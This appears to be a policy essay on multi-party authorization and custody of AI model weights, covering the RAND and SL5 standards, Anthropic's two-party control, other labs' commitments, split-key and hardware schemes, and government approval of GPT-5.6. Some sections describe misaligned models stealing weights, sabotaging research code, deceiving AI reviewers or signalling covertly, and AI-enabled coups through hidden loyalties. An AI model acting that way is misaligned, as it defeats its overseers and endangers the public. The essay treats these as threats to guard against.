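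The draft's possible solutions all involve the state, through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers to investigate staff. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's report, makes the more specific proposal that the US cybersecurity agency CISA work with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency to design screening for AI staff. Such screening might require exceptions to employment law, for which US nuclear regulation offers a precedent.

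Nevo wants companies to harden every route to the weights against "unilateral modification". The essay does not name a two-person rule, but multi-party authorization is one obvious way to do this. Nevo also suggests that the government may have to protect key individuals who could undermine security on their own. Two-person rules would reduce the number of such individuals, so an attacker would gain less by threatening any one person.

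Government teams would also test important AI systems by attacking them every three months, sometimes with an insider's credentials. With one set of credentials, a team could test whether a lone insider could get around the second approver. To test for collusion, the team would need a second set or would have to trick a real approver into agreeing.

### Misaligned models

Thiergart and colleagues leave measures aimed specifically at misaligned models to later versions, and rely for now on the overlap with defences against hostile states. The overlap covers attempts to steal or copy weights, since a limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a spy or a model is trying to send the weights out. They also warn that an advanced model might communicate secretly by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions, which the shielded racks around enclave systems would help to block.

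Sabotage is harder to prevent with multi-party authorization. A misaligned model assigned to write research code could hide a flaw in work that people then approve. Two reviewers provide little protection if neither understands the code, or if both rely on the same AI system to explain it. The draft warns of code designed to deceive AI reviewers. Postponing these measures leaves a serious gap in the standard, since its main use case is a company where AI systems do most of the research.

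### The cost to researchers

The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about SL4 and SL5 measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some believed that the weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, unjustified or impractical. Some experts saw output limits as extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely hamper legitimate use.

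The SL5 draft gives the objectors some support. It requires each enclave to stay within a single facility and bars direct network connections between enclaves. Companies that train a model across several data centres might therefore have to stop doing so or exchange updates on physical media. Thiergart and colleagues mention a daily exchange as a speculative possibility and ask for better ideas.

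Part of the answer is to restrict what people can do with the weights instead of simply removing their access. RAND argues that well-designed interfaces let more people work with a model safely. The draft Security Level 5 standard similarly allows quick experiments in the wider network while keeping strict rules for the enclave.

The other part is to prepare SL5 now without necessarily using it yet. Nevo argues that developing the tools does not in itself slow AI progress. In this view, government support is necessary because a company bears only part of the harm from a compromised model and would fall behind competitors if it alone invested heavily in security.

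This answers the objection to paying the full cost today, but a company that takes six months to switch on SL5 cannot recover weights stolen in the fifth month. A model that turned out to be more dangerous than expected would have weaker protection during those six months. Nevo proposes small government-backed facilities that could take in such models in an emergency.

A company can start requiring a second approver before any of these buildings exist, using the software and staff it already has. RAND includes dual authorization two levels below SL5.

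## Two-party control inside AI companies

Anthropic requires a second approver for access to its weights. It argued for the rule in 2023, described a working version in 2025, and has published its current commitments on the subject. Other companies have published less about who must approve an employee's access to a model.

### From proposal to practice

In a July 2023 post, Anthropic called two-party control "necessary to secure advanced AI systems". It wanted the rule to cover every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, a much broader scope than the weights alone. It argued that large technology companies already used the method to defend against their most capable attackers and against insiders, and that even a young AI company could afford it.

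Anthropic suggested that governments spread the rule by making it a condition of their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. Many frontier developers rent their computers from US cloud providers, so the condition would reach much of the industry before any new law did. A 2021 US executive order worked in a similar way, leading software companies to invest in secure development to keep their federal contracts. However, a condition on a cloud provider would bind the provider's staff, but not necessarily the employees of the AI company that rents the machines.

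Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company implemented two-party control. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution. Two-party control was among more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second party's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

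This is narrower than the 2023 proposal because it covers access to weights but not every system around them. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic extended the description to "other sensitive resources" but did not name them publicly, and it redacted part of the entry for public safety. The secrecy is understandable, since a full list would show a thief what the rule leaves out, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the company requires two people to change the list of approvers.

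### One request, step by step

Suppose an engineer needs to inspect a damaged weights file on one of the machines that run Claude. This example follows Anthropic's actual steps.

She first authenticates with her security key, a small device that works only with the genuine login site, so a criminal who lures her to a fake login page gets nothing he can use. Stealing the key is not enough on its own. According to the February 2026 report, only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems containing weights, and those systems reject requests from outside approved network locations. None of this helps if malware already controls her laptop, because it can wait for her to log in and then act in her name.

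Next she writes a justification, which gives the approver a claim to check and leaves a record. If she asked to repair one file and then copied the whole model, investigators could see the difference. The justification stops few attacks by itself, because an intruder who has read her messages could invent a plausible one.

The second party's approval stops malware or a thief who controls only one account. Because the approval comes at the time of the request, the approver can call the requester to check that she really made it. If approval were given weeks in advance, anyone who later took over the account could use it. Anthropic does not specify who may approve, how many approvers there are or whether they must understand the task. The two employees also presumably use the same login system and similar company laptops, so one flaw could compromise both.

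Automatic expiry limits when a stolen account can be used to reach the weights. If the engineer needs two four-hour sessions a month, her account has access for 8 of about 720 hours, or roughly 1% of the time, rather than the constant access a standing permission would give. An intruder who waits for one of her sessions can still get in without a new approval. Anthropic reduces this risk by making privileged cloud accounts authenticate again every hour.

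During the session she may work alone, since the control Anthropic describes does not include two-person integrity. Other controls have to stop her from taking the weights. Anthropic restricts where anyone can save them and limits how fast data can leave the secure environment. In May 2025, it called these limits "preliminary" and expected them to become low enough only over time.

The company considered six routes of attack when it designed ASL-3. Two-party control most directly addresses three of them: compromised employee devices, physical attacks (including coercion of an employee), and attempts to expand limited access. It does much less against malicious code in a software library or a flaw in the cloud systems, because an attacker using either route may be able to act through a program that routinely reads the weights without human approval.

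The requests also make monitoring easier. When few people have access at any moment, the security team has fewer legitimate sessions to review, and a session with no matching approval is an obvious warning sign.

By August 2026, Anthropic had still not fully reached its 2023 goal of ending standing access. Its post that month, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), listed "reducing human and automated accounts with standing access" to systems containing weights or customer data among the results of a security drive that began in April. The automated accounts matter because a deployed model needs programs that can read its weights at any time, and people cannot approve each read.

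### The insiders left out of scope

The ASL-3 security standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, but not "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic distinguishes the two kinds of insider by access, not skill. A basic insider has no persistent or temporary access to systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request temporary access. The standard therefore covers an accountant without access who tries to break into those systems, however skilled he is, but not an engineer who already has access, even if she has no skill at theft.

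The exclusion covers exactly the people two-party control is meant to guard against. Anthropic still makes them ask for approval, but it does not claim that its defences as a whole would stop one of them from stealing a model. The steps above show why. A dishonest engineer can wait for a genuine task, get a colleague's approval without lying about the task, and then misuse the session.

Two-party control is much stronger against an intruder using a stolen account than against the employee who owns it. An intruder in the engineer's account knows her work less well than she does and risks a colleague asking her about the request. The standard lists criminal hackers among the attackers it should stop and makes no exception for those who steal a powerful employee's login.

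Until May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It widened the exclusion that month, when it also activated ASL-3. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, explains why. The weapons scenario behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that reliably defeats its safeguards, was more likely than theft to lead to this. It also argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. The other scenario it considered, in which AI systems sabotage the company from within, generally does not depend on stolen weights.

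The first part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because a single employee who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not fix the leak as it can fix a jailbreak. The case for the exclusion therefore depends on it being very unlikely that any employee would do this. That may be true of a small group, but Anthropic has not published the group's size.

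In 2025, the company had argued that it did not need protection against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state hackers. By February 2026, it was giving another reason and acknowledged that it lacked this protection, writing that defending against such attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both statements can be true, but the acknowledgment is more useful to anyone deciding how far to rely on the control.

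Anthropic does not think the exclusion should last. In its 2026 policy, it recommends that the whole industry contain even malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, "up to and including the company's CEO", once AI can automate the work of top research teams. It does not promise to do this alone. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI will be this capable as soon as early 2027. The roadmap's broad programme of security improvements has a target date of July 2027, so Anthropic could need this protection before it has finished preparing.

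### Exceptions and bypasses

In the May 2025 report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, along with better tracking of whether staff resolved exceptions on time. It did not specify how many exceptions and bypasses there were, or whether any of them affected two-party control.

Some exceptions to two-party control are hard to avoid in a growing company. An old system may not support the approval software, or an automated job may fail at night because nobody is awake to approve it. But an attacker needs only one exception to get around the control. RAND's rule for changes to sensitive code at Security Level 3 permits no bypass, and the same standard would make sense for access to weights. Otherwise, a company could require two people to approve each exception and give every exception an expiry date, as Anthropic does with access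 itself.

### Whether a cloud host's staff are insiders

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude through their own cloud services, so the weights also sit on machines that Anthropic does not run. This has led to a dispute over the definition of a sophisticated insider, which refers to access to "systems that process model weights". A data centre manager may have physical access to such a system without permission to read the weights on it.

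One critic argued in an online debate that Anthropic had a problem whether or not these managers and their executives count as sophisticated insiders. If they do, the standard leaves out many people who work for other companies and whose interests differ from Anthropic's. If they do not, Anthropic has promised to be highly protected against them, and the critic thought it probably was not.

An Anthropic employee replied that a "sophisticated insider" meant someone with authorized access to the weights. Host staff who had physical access to the machines but no authorized access to the weights were therefore in scope, and the employee had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them. The employee stressed that this judgement was not theirs to make, and could not explain why the definition referred to systems instead of weights.

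Another participant defended the hosts. Amazon's Nitro system, for example, gives Amazon staff no way to log in and read a customer's data, and an outside security firm found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critic answered that people with unlimited physical access to the hardware have other methods, and that a moderately skilled team could extract unencrypted weights from a typical running rack.

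The critic has the stronger argument about wording, since physical access to a machine is a form of access to a system. The security question is harder to settle. Blocking logins does not prevent an attack on the hardware, and commercial AI chips are generally not designed to withstand one. But a technician would need skill, equipment and undisturbed time to carry out such an attack, and the host's own guards and cameras are meant to deny them that time.

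Anthropic's second approver cannot stop a technician at an outside host from opening a rack, because the technician does not send Anthropic a request, so the host has to provide the protection. Under ASL-3, outside hosts must have security controls equivalent to Anthropic's, including protection against insiders and "access approval controls for model deployments". It is unclear from that phrase whether two people must approve, or whether either of them must come from Anthropic.

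The February 2026 report repeats the disputed definition. Anthropic could end the argument about wording by stating separately how it treats people who are allowed to read the weights and people who can only reach the machines. The question will also change as the company builds its own data centres, because it will then have to control the technicians itself. It added a physical security goal for these data centres to its roadmap in October 2026.

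### What Anthropic now promises

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 does not mention two-party control. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls", but says the specifics may change. Anthropic could therefore replace two-party control with something it considers at least as strong.

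Another clause strengthens the rule by requiring Anthropic either to keep safeguards as its Risk Reports describe them or to track and report noteworthy changes. The February report lists "multi-party access controls" among the safeguards in place, so Anthropic's policy would let it drop them only if it reported the change.

Anthropic avoids lists of required controls because it found them too rigid. This reasoning has some merit, since a technical barrier that nobody can open may be better than relying on a tired colleague's approval. However, outsiders can hardly judge whether a replacement control is as strong as the original when the company has redacted details of the original.

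The roadmap puts more emphasis on monitoring insiders than on requiring their approval. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. This would help with the engineer in the example, whose approved session nobody has to watch. But an alarm may come too late, so monitoring works best combined with approval, which limits who can get in.

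The policy does apply a form of multi-party authorization to some of the company's largest decisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, must both approve each Risk Report and decide whether it supports plans to develop or release models. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, must also approve the report. The first two approvals are only a modest check on the chief executive because both come from the same management. The board and the trust provide a more independent check, but their approval is required only in that case.

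### What other companies commit to

The safety policies of other companies contain few comparable promises. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table below compares some of their wording on access with that in Anthropic's later documents. The other companies' entries date from December 2025. They cover only published commitments, so a company may well use two-party control without having promised it.

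| Document | Commitment on access | Does this wording require a second approver? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Risk Report, February 2026 | A second employee approves requests for weights | Yes, as a description of current practice |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Only indirectly |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | "Access Management" for models with High capability | No, though it could include one |
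| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Security levels in line with RAND's | Only indirectly, from level 3 |
| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Limit access to the most capable models' weights to core research, safety and security teams | No |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* | At critical risk, limit access to a few experts | No |
| Cohere, *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* | Strict controls, including temporary access given when needed | No |

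OpenAI requires access management as one of six groups of security practices for models that reach its "High" capability threshold. For models that reach the higher "Critical" threshold, it also requires additional safeguards during development, even if it never releases the models. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of companies' internal models, welcomes that principle but criticizes OpenAI for leaving the additional measures vague or unstated. The essay also reports some evidence that OpenAI is taking steps similar to Anthropic's, though OpenAI has published less detail about them.

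Whether Google DeepMind has committed to requiring a second approver depends on how one reads its reference to RAND's security levels. RAND introduces a second approver at Security Level 3, but Google DeepMind adopts the levels as goals and expects the concrete measures to change. It recommends level 2 for models that could help people make biological weapons, level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that can automate AI research, though it argues that the whole field must adopt level 4 together. Even if Google DeepMind followed RAND's list exactly, it might therefore not require a second approver for models that could help people make biological weapons, the risk for which Anthropic introduced one.

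Microsoft and Meta limit who may have access, which reduces the number of people who could steal the weights but does not stop any one of them from acting alone. Cohere grants temporary access, which resembles the expiry step in Anthropic's system, and restricts access to unreleased weights further. However, temporary access does not by itself involve a colleague's consent.

Public rules could make such promises binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that wrote two-party control into its framework would have to keep using that control or change the framework. Anthropic addresses such laws in compliance frameworks separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers based largely on a model's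 capabilities. A company can use such a tier to decide when a model needs stronger protection, but not how many people should have to approve access to it.

### Who checks that the control works

Outsiders have examined parts of Anthropic's security. By May 2025, the company held several certifications that required audits, including the widely used SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. Third parties had also reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also hires specialists to attack its systems. These checks are useful evidence of a serious security programme, but Anthropic has not published a test showing that nobody can reach the weights without a second person's approval.

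Under the policy in force in 2025, Anthropic expected independent auditors to use sampling to test whether its security controls worked in practice. The 2026 version has no equivalent passage. It provides for a third party to check roughly once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but the check does not cover results. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it concerns models that cross the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time. These reviewers would see nearly all the redacted text, from which they could learn what the rule is supposed to do but not whether staff follow it.

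*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second such report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers it uses to block dangerous requests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap was still open when Anthropic published its February report, and the company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. The gap did not involve access to weights, but it shows that a company can describe a safeguard in good faith without knowing where it is missing.

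The same outlet reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model over the internet. They used several models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. This access remained available for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026. The contractors could use the model but did not obtain its weights, so two-party control over weights would not have stopped them. A company worried about misuse of a dangerous model may also want to require a second person's approval for decisions about who can use it, at least when the model's safeguards have been reduced.

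An auditor could test two-party control with fairly little effort. The auditor would take a month's records of every time a person accessed the weights, check that each access had two valid approvals, and then try to access the weights using only one employee's account. To be convincing, the records would have to come from the storage systems, because the approval software cannot record a session that bypassed it. Anthropic recently committed to hosting independent evaluators inside the company with deeper access than outside testers usually have. They could run this test if their access includes security records.

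## Sharing the keys with governments and other outsiders

An outside key holder is harder for a chief executive to pressure or replace than an approver who works for the company, because the company neither pays nor appoints the outsider. Candidates include government agencies, foreign states and independent institutes. Many people who favour outside keys worry less about theft than about what the lawful owner of a very capable model might do with it.

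### The coup argument

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar set out this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought. A coup normally needs many helpers. Soldiers have to follow the plotters and officials have to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse or raise the alarm. The report argues that sufficiently capable AI could do the helpers' work instead, so a very small group, or even one person, could take power in an established democracy.

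This could happen in several ways. A political or military leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey the leader alone. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design until nobody could stop them.

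Outside keys help most against exclusive access. A chief executive who needs a foreign institute's consent to start an unrestricted copy of a model cannot do so in secret. Keys do little against a hidden loyalty in the model, since the holders would approve the model if tests had not revealed the loyalty. A government key gives no protection against a plotter who runs that government. If the chief executive and the president are working together, a scheme with keys only at the company and its own government fails, so at least one required key holder should be outside the control of both.

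Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend distributing authority more widely than keys alone would. They want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders. They also want governments to increase oversight of these projects and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Most of these measures let more people use AI or see how others use it, but don't give them a veto. For example, a legislature with access to the same model as the executive could use it to examine the executive's plans, but would need a key to block the executive's own use of the model.

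The legislature can use the model over a network while the weights stay in one well-guarded place, so sharing the model's abilities doesn't require more copies of its weights.

### From encrypted file to running model

A company can break a promise to consult outsiders. It can make their consent technically necessary by encrypting the weights and giving the outsiders shares of the key. For example, the company, two government agencies, a university and a foreign institute could hold one share each, and any three of them together could decrypt the weights.

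1. The company stores the weights encrypted and divides the decryption key into five shares, so that one or two holders learn nothing from theirs. It should create and split the key inside secure hardware, because a person who splits it by hand has seen the whole key.
2. When the company wants to start the model on a server, each holder sends the server a challenge, a random number that is good for one use.
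3. The chip answers by remote attestation. Its signed statement contains the challenges, a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, and a new public key that others can use to encrypt messages to it. The challenges show that the statement is fresh and not a copy of an old one.
4. Each holder checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it approved. If both are in order, the holder encrypts its share so that only this chip can read it, and sends it.
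5. Once three shares have arrived, the chip rebuilds the key in its protected memory, decrypts the weights and runs the model.

The chip has to do the last step, because an administrator who rebuilt the key on a laptop could keep it.

After the last step, the weights are decrypted and only the hardware protects them. If a flaw lets the server's owner read the chip's memory, the owner can read the weights without the consent of any of the five holders, however independent they are. A holder that regrets consenting cannot take its share back and can only refuse to provide it the next time the server restarts. Before consenting, however, a holder can insist on a program that shuts itself down after, say, a week.

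Short-lived approvals give the holders more control but also more work. A popular model runs on many servers, some of which restart every day, so the holders would soon automate their replies. They would then be approving in advance a program and a type of machine, much as the SL5 draft has people approve a program once rather than each time it runs.

Split custody also leaves two problems that better chips alone would not solve. First, the company trained the model, so it may have another, unencrypted copy of the weights, and the holders' shares give them little control until any such copy is deleted. Second, the keys control which program runs, but not what people ask the model to do. Holders who fear misuse by the company's leaders therefore need to approve a program that includes the model's safeguards and keeps a usage log that the leaders cannot switch off.

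### Chips that need several signatures

One proposal would build the outsiders' control into the AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure containing an AI chip and a second processor, the "guarantee processor". All data entering or leaving the enclosure passes through this second processor. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its secrets, including the private key with which it signs its attestations. It could also blow microscopic fuses in the AI chip, making it useless to a thief.

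The guarantee processor can encrypt weights before they leave the device so that only certain other devices can decrypt them. If a company trained a model entirely on devices whose guarantee processors enforced this rule, the company would never have an unencrypted copy outside those devices, which would close the gap left by training.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees can have one key holder or several. According to Petrie and colleagues, the power to set a device's rules could lie with anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. The design offers only approved hardware if the owner alone sets the rules, but it becomes multi-party authorization between governments if several states must agree on them. For example, the devices could require several states' approval for large new training runs if milder measures fail.

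*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report, describes a simple way to share this power. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states. All of them would have to sign any new version of the firmware, the built-in software that contains the rules. Each version would expire after a fixed time, such as three months, but a majority of approvers could extend it. The manufacturer would put the approvers' public keys into each device during assembly, which should make the list of approvers much harder to change than a setting in ordinary approval software.

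With five states as approvers, a new rule would need all five signatures, while extending the existing rules would need only three. A single state could therefore block a new rule by refusing to sign, but it could not shut down everyone's chips. If three states refused an extension, the rules would lapse, and the devices would stop working or fall back to a basic set of permitted uses, such as computing in small clusters.

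The devices could also require a licence for particular actions. A licence might need the signature of any one of a group of governments, of a majority, or of all of them. If one signature is enough, no single government can shut down a developer it dislikes, but the developer needs only one friendly government to go ahead with something dangerous. If all must sign, any of them can block a training run, whether the run is dangerous or harmless. A majority rule seems the best default, for much the same reasons that favour two-of-three inside a company.

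Licences should also expire, because a chip's owner controls what reaches it and can block a signal to stop. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely is to use a licence that expires unless someone renews it.

The devices would have trouble judging intent, because a model searching software for security flaws does much the same computation whether its user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. Strong enclosures and reliable checks could also take several years to develop, and Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions may be less secure. In April 2025, they noted that existing secure modes on AI chips did not yet support work spread across several chips, which large models need. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) therefore also considers retrofitted hardware and changes to firmware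 or software alone, which might arrive sooner than a new chip.

### Joint custody by several states

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a single international project in which several countries would build and jointly own artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Its author expects most of the benefit to come from the project having a monopoly on developing AGI and making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

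Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network, is a better model than the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or CERN, the European physics laboratory. Those two are the more usual comparisons, but the paper argues that people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce, not for war or science.

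Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes that the project encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other member countries. The data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of all founding members could access. The plan requires several holders, and no single government could reach all of them.

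Members also vote, and the United States has 52% of the votes, so it can pass any simple-majority decision alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. If there were nine founding members, the United States would need at least five of the others to agree, and any four could block a major decision. The other members cannot pass anything without the United States, because they have only 48% of the votes between them.

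The encrypted parts matter because a government that controls the data centres can ignore a vote. Their value depends on how many are needed to run the model. If all of them are needed, any founding member can stop the project by withholding its part. If the United States and two close allies have enough parts between them, the other members have votes but no practical veto. A threshold of two-thirds of the founding members would make sense, since it would match the rule for major decisions.

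The kill switches apply once the members have combined their parts and the model is running. If any one leader can use them alone, the plan sensibly requires many to agree to start the model but only one to stop it. But a host government that wanted to keep its half of the data centres running could cut the line to the switch. Licences that expire would be harder to defeat, because the host would have to break into the hardware rather than cut a cable.

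### A vendor's standard for approved hardware

Some of this technology is already moving into commercial products. OPAQUE, a company that sells secure computing, released its Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). It is meant for an AI company whose customers want to run its model on their own machines. Otherwise, the AI company has only a contract to rely on once the weights are on a customer's server.

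The manifest keeps the weights encrypted until the server proves that it meets conditions set by the model's builder. The proof works roughly as in the five-holder example, but a single "key broker" sends the challenge, checks the reply and releases the key only if everything matches. The builder can also withdraw access later if conditions change.

This exchange requires approved hardware but doesn't require several key holders. The builder sets the conditions and the broker applies them, so a chief executive who controls both can release the weights to any machine. An AI company could turn the exchange into multi-party authorization by splitting its key among several brokers run by different institutions. It would also need rules about who runs the brokers and how many must agree.

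OPAQUE's public demonstration is weak evidence that the protection works, because it runs the broker and the protected program as one ordinary process on the user's computer, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying tests make 91 checks of the standard's logic, but they also use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic checks of AI chips. The company says it has run the exchange on real hardware, including an NVIDIA H100 chip and servers with AMD and Intel processors. A builder would still have to test the machines it plans to use.

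Every scheme in this section that relies on attestation has a more basic weakness. An attacker who extracts the signing key from a chip could use it elsewhere to sign valid attestations, pose as an approved chip and receive the weights. Pogorelec notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on secure chips and that OPAQUE does not claim to have solved the problem. Five independent holders would offer no more protection than one if all five trusted the same signature, so some of them should ask for different evidence, such as a report from an inspector who has examined the machine at the data centre.

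### How the US government approved GPT-5.6 customers

In the summer of 2026, the US government held something close to an outside key, without any special hardware. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff in late June that the company would first offer its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that the government had asked for this limit and would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Altman wrote that this was "not our preferred long term model".

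The request followed an executive order that provided for voluntary government review of new models. Washenko (2026) commented in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, "So much for voluntary review." The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had pressed for the phased release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Altman and warned him not to proceed without approval from more agencies.

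The preview lasted about two weeks. Stan (2026) reported on 8 July, in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, that the preview had reached about 20 vetted partners when the Commerce Department cleared the model for wide release.

The preview was a form of multi-party authorization, because two independent parties had to approve each of these customers. However, the government held no share of any cryptographic key. OpenAI kept the weights and ran the servers, and no publicly known technical barrier would have stopped it from admitting an unapproved customer. It had good reason not to, because the government had forced its competitor Anthropic to withdraw a model only weeks earlier.

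The approvals determined only which outside organizations could use the model, not who inside OpenAI could use it or copy its weights, so they would not have stopped a senior employee from using it in secret. *AI-Enabled Coups* advises sharing frontier systems with multiple stakeholders. Limiting early access to the government's chosen partners runs against that advice, although two weeks is a short time and the government's stated concern was security.

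The procedure also could not have continued unchanged after the preview, because officials can review 20 organizations one at a time but not the many millions of people who use OpenAI's products. A permanent version would have to approve categories of customer, or concentrate on the few customers who want a model with fewer safeguards.

### Observers and key holders

Other outsiders have gained closer access to AI companies' systems and staff without gaining this power to block. Anthropic's auditors, and the independent evaluators it has promised to host, may find problems that a distant key holder would miss.

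A simple way to tell the two roles apart is to ask what happens if the outsider does nothing.

| Outsider | Role | If the outsider does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| US government in the GPT-5.6 preview | Approves each customer | The customer gets no access |
| One state in the flexible-guarantee design | Signs new rules | The old rules remain if a majority extends them |
| One of five holders in a three-of-five scheme | Releases a key share | The model starts if three others consent |
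| Embedded evaluator without a veto | Examines models and practices | The company can go ahead |
| Auditor | Checks records and controls | The company can go ahead |

The European Union's AI Office has stronger powers than an invited evaluator because a company cannot simply refuse it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence and security institute RUSI, points to two articles of the EU's AI Act that allow the office to demand information, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to do so. Neither article requires the office's consent before a model is started or released, so the office acts only as an observer under them.

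Observers can still change what a company does. An evaluator who reports a dangerous finding to the board, a regulator or the press may cause the company to stop. This works only if the evaluator is free to speak and someone else has the power and the will to act. It also takes time, which may not matter if standards are slipping slowly but would matter a great deal if someone were about to copy the weights.

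Key holders in turn need observers with access to the company who can examine a program and explain it. A foreign institute asked to release its share of the key sees only the program's fingerprint and can't tell from that what the program does. Ideally, evaluators inside the company would report directly to the key holders outside it, so that the key holders don't have to rely on the company's own account when deciding whether to refuse.

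RUSI adds that outside evaluators have no shared understanding of what access is "sufficient", and that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. Companies are also reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. They might resist a key holder even more strongly, since it could stop them immediately.

### Deadlock

The more independent the holders are, the more likely they are to disagree, and a model that needs approval from all of them can sit unused until they agree. An urgent security update might have to wait for a signature from a government in the middle of an election, while a competitor without outside holders would keep operating.

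The designs reduce this risk in different ways. In the flexible-guarantee scheme, existing rules stay in force as long as a majority supports them, so a dispute over new rules does not stop ordinary work. Forethought's design gives other countries a say in only a limited number of decisions and leaves daily matters to the United States, which Forethought thinks would make the project more feasible and less bureaucratic. Requiring approval from fewer than all the key holders also helps.

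The risk in Forethought's answer is that daily matters could include who may use the model and for what, which is where a coup by exclusive access would start. The short list of shared decisions should therefore include any use of the model without its normal safeguards and any change that hides its use from the other members.

The GPT-5.6 preview shows that an outside approver can reach a decision in weeks, even with several agencies involved. It is only one case, though, and both sides wanted the release to go ahead. Lutnick's call shows that the number of approvers can grow during the process. If a company does not know how many signatures it needs, it cannot tell whether a delay is a deadlock. A fixed list of holders and a deadline for giving reasons would prevent much of this.

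### Political leverage

A government that can block a model can also demand something in return for its consent. Anthropic's recent dispute with the US government makes this a practical concern. After the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the government designated it a supply chain risk. According to the news outlet SAN, a judge found that Anthropic would probably succeed in its claim that this was unlawful retaliation and suspended the designation while the case continued.

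RUSI warns that a company in this position has little leverage to refuse "voluntary" access. It is also concerned about secrecy, because the executive order uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government may preview, and outsiders cannot judge whether officials apply it fairly. The GPT-5.6 approvals had the same problem. IBTimes UK's *GPT-5.6 Rollout Delayed* reported that nobody had published how officials would decide or which customers would qualify.

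Published criteria, written reasons for each refusal and a right of appeal would help. RUSI argues that a shared standard would leave companies better able to resist political pressure, though it would not remove that pressure. A government could publish the kinds of risk that justify a refusal while keeping the details of a dangerous capability secret.

Spreading the keys is another protection. If any three of five holders can release a model, a government with one key cannot by itself block a release to extract concessions from the company. But it keeps its ordinary powers over a company within its borders, however the keys are divided.

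### Seizure by the host state

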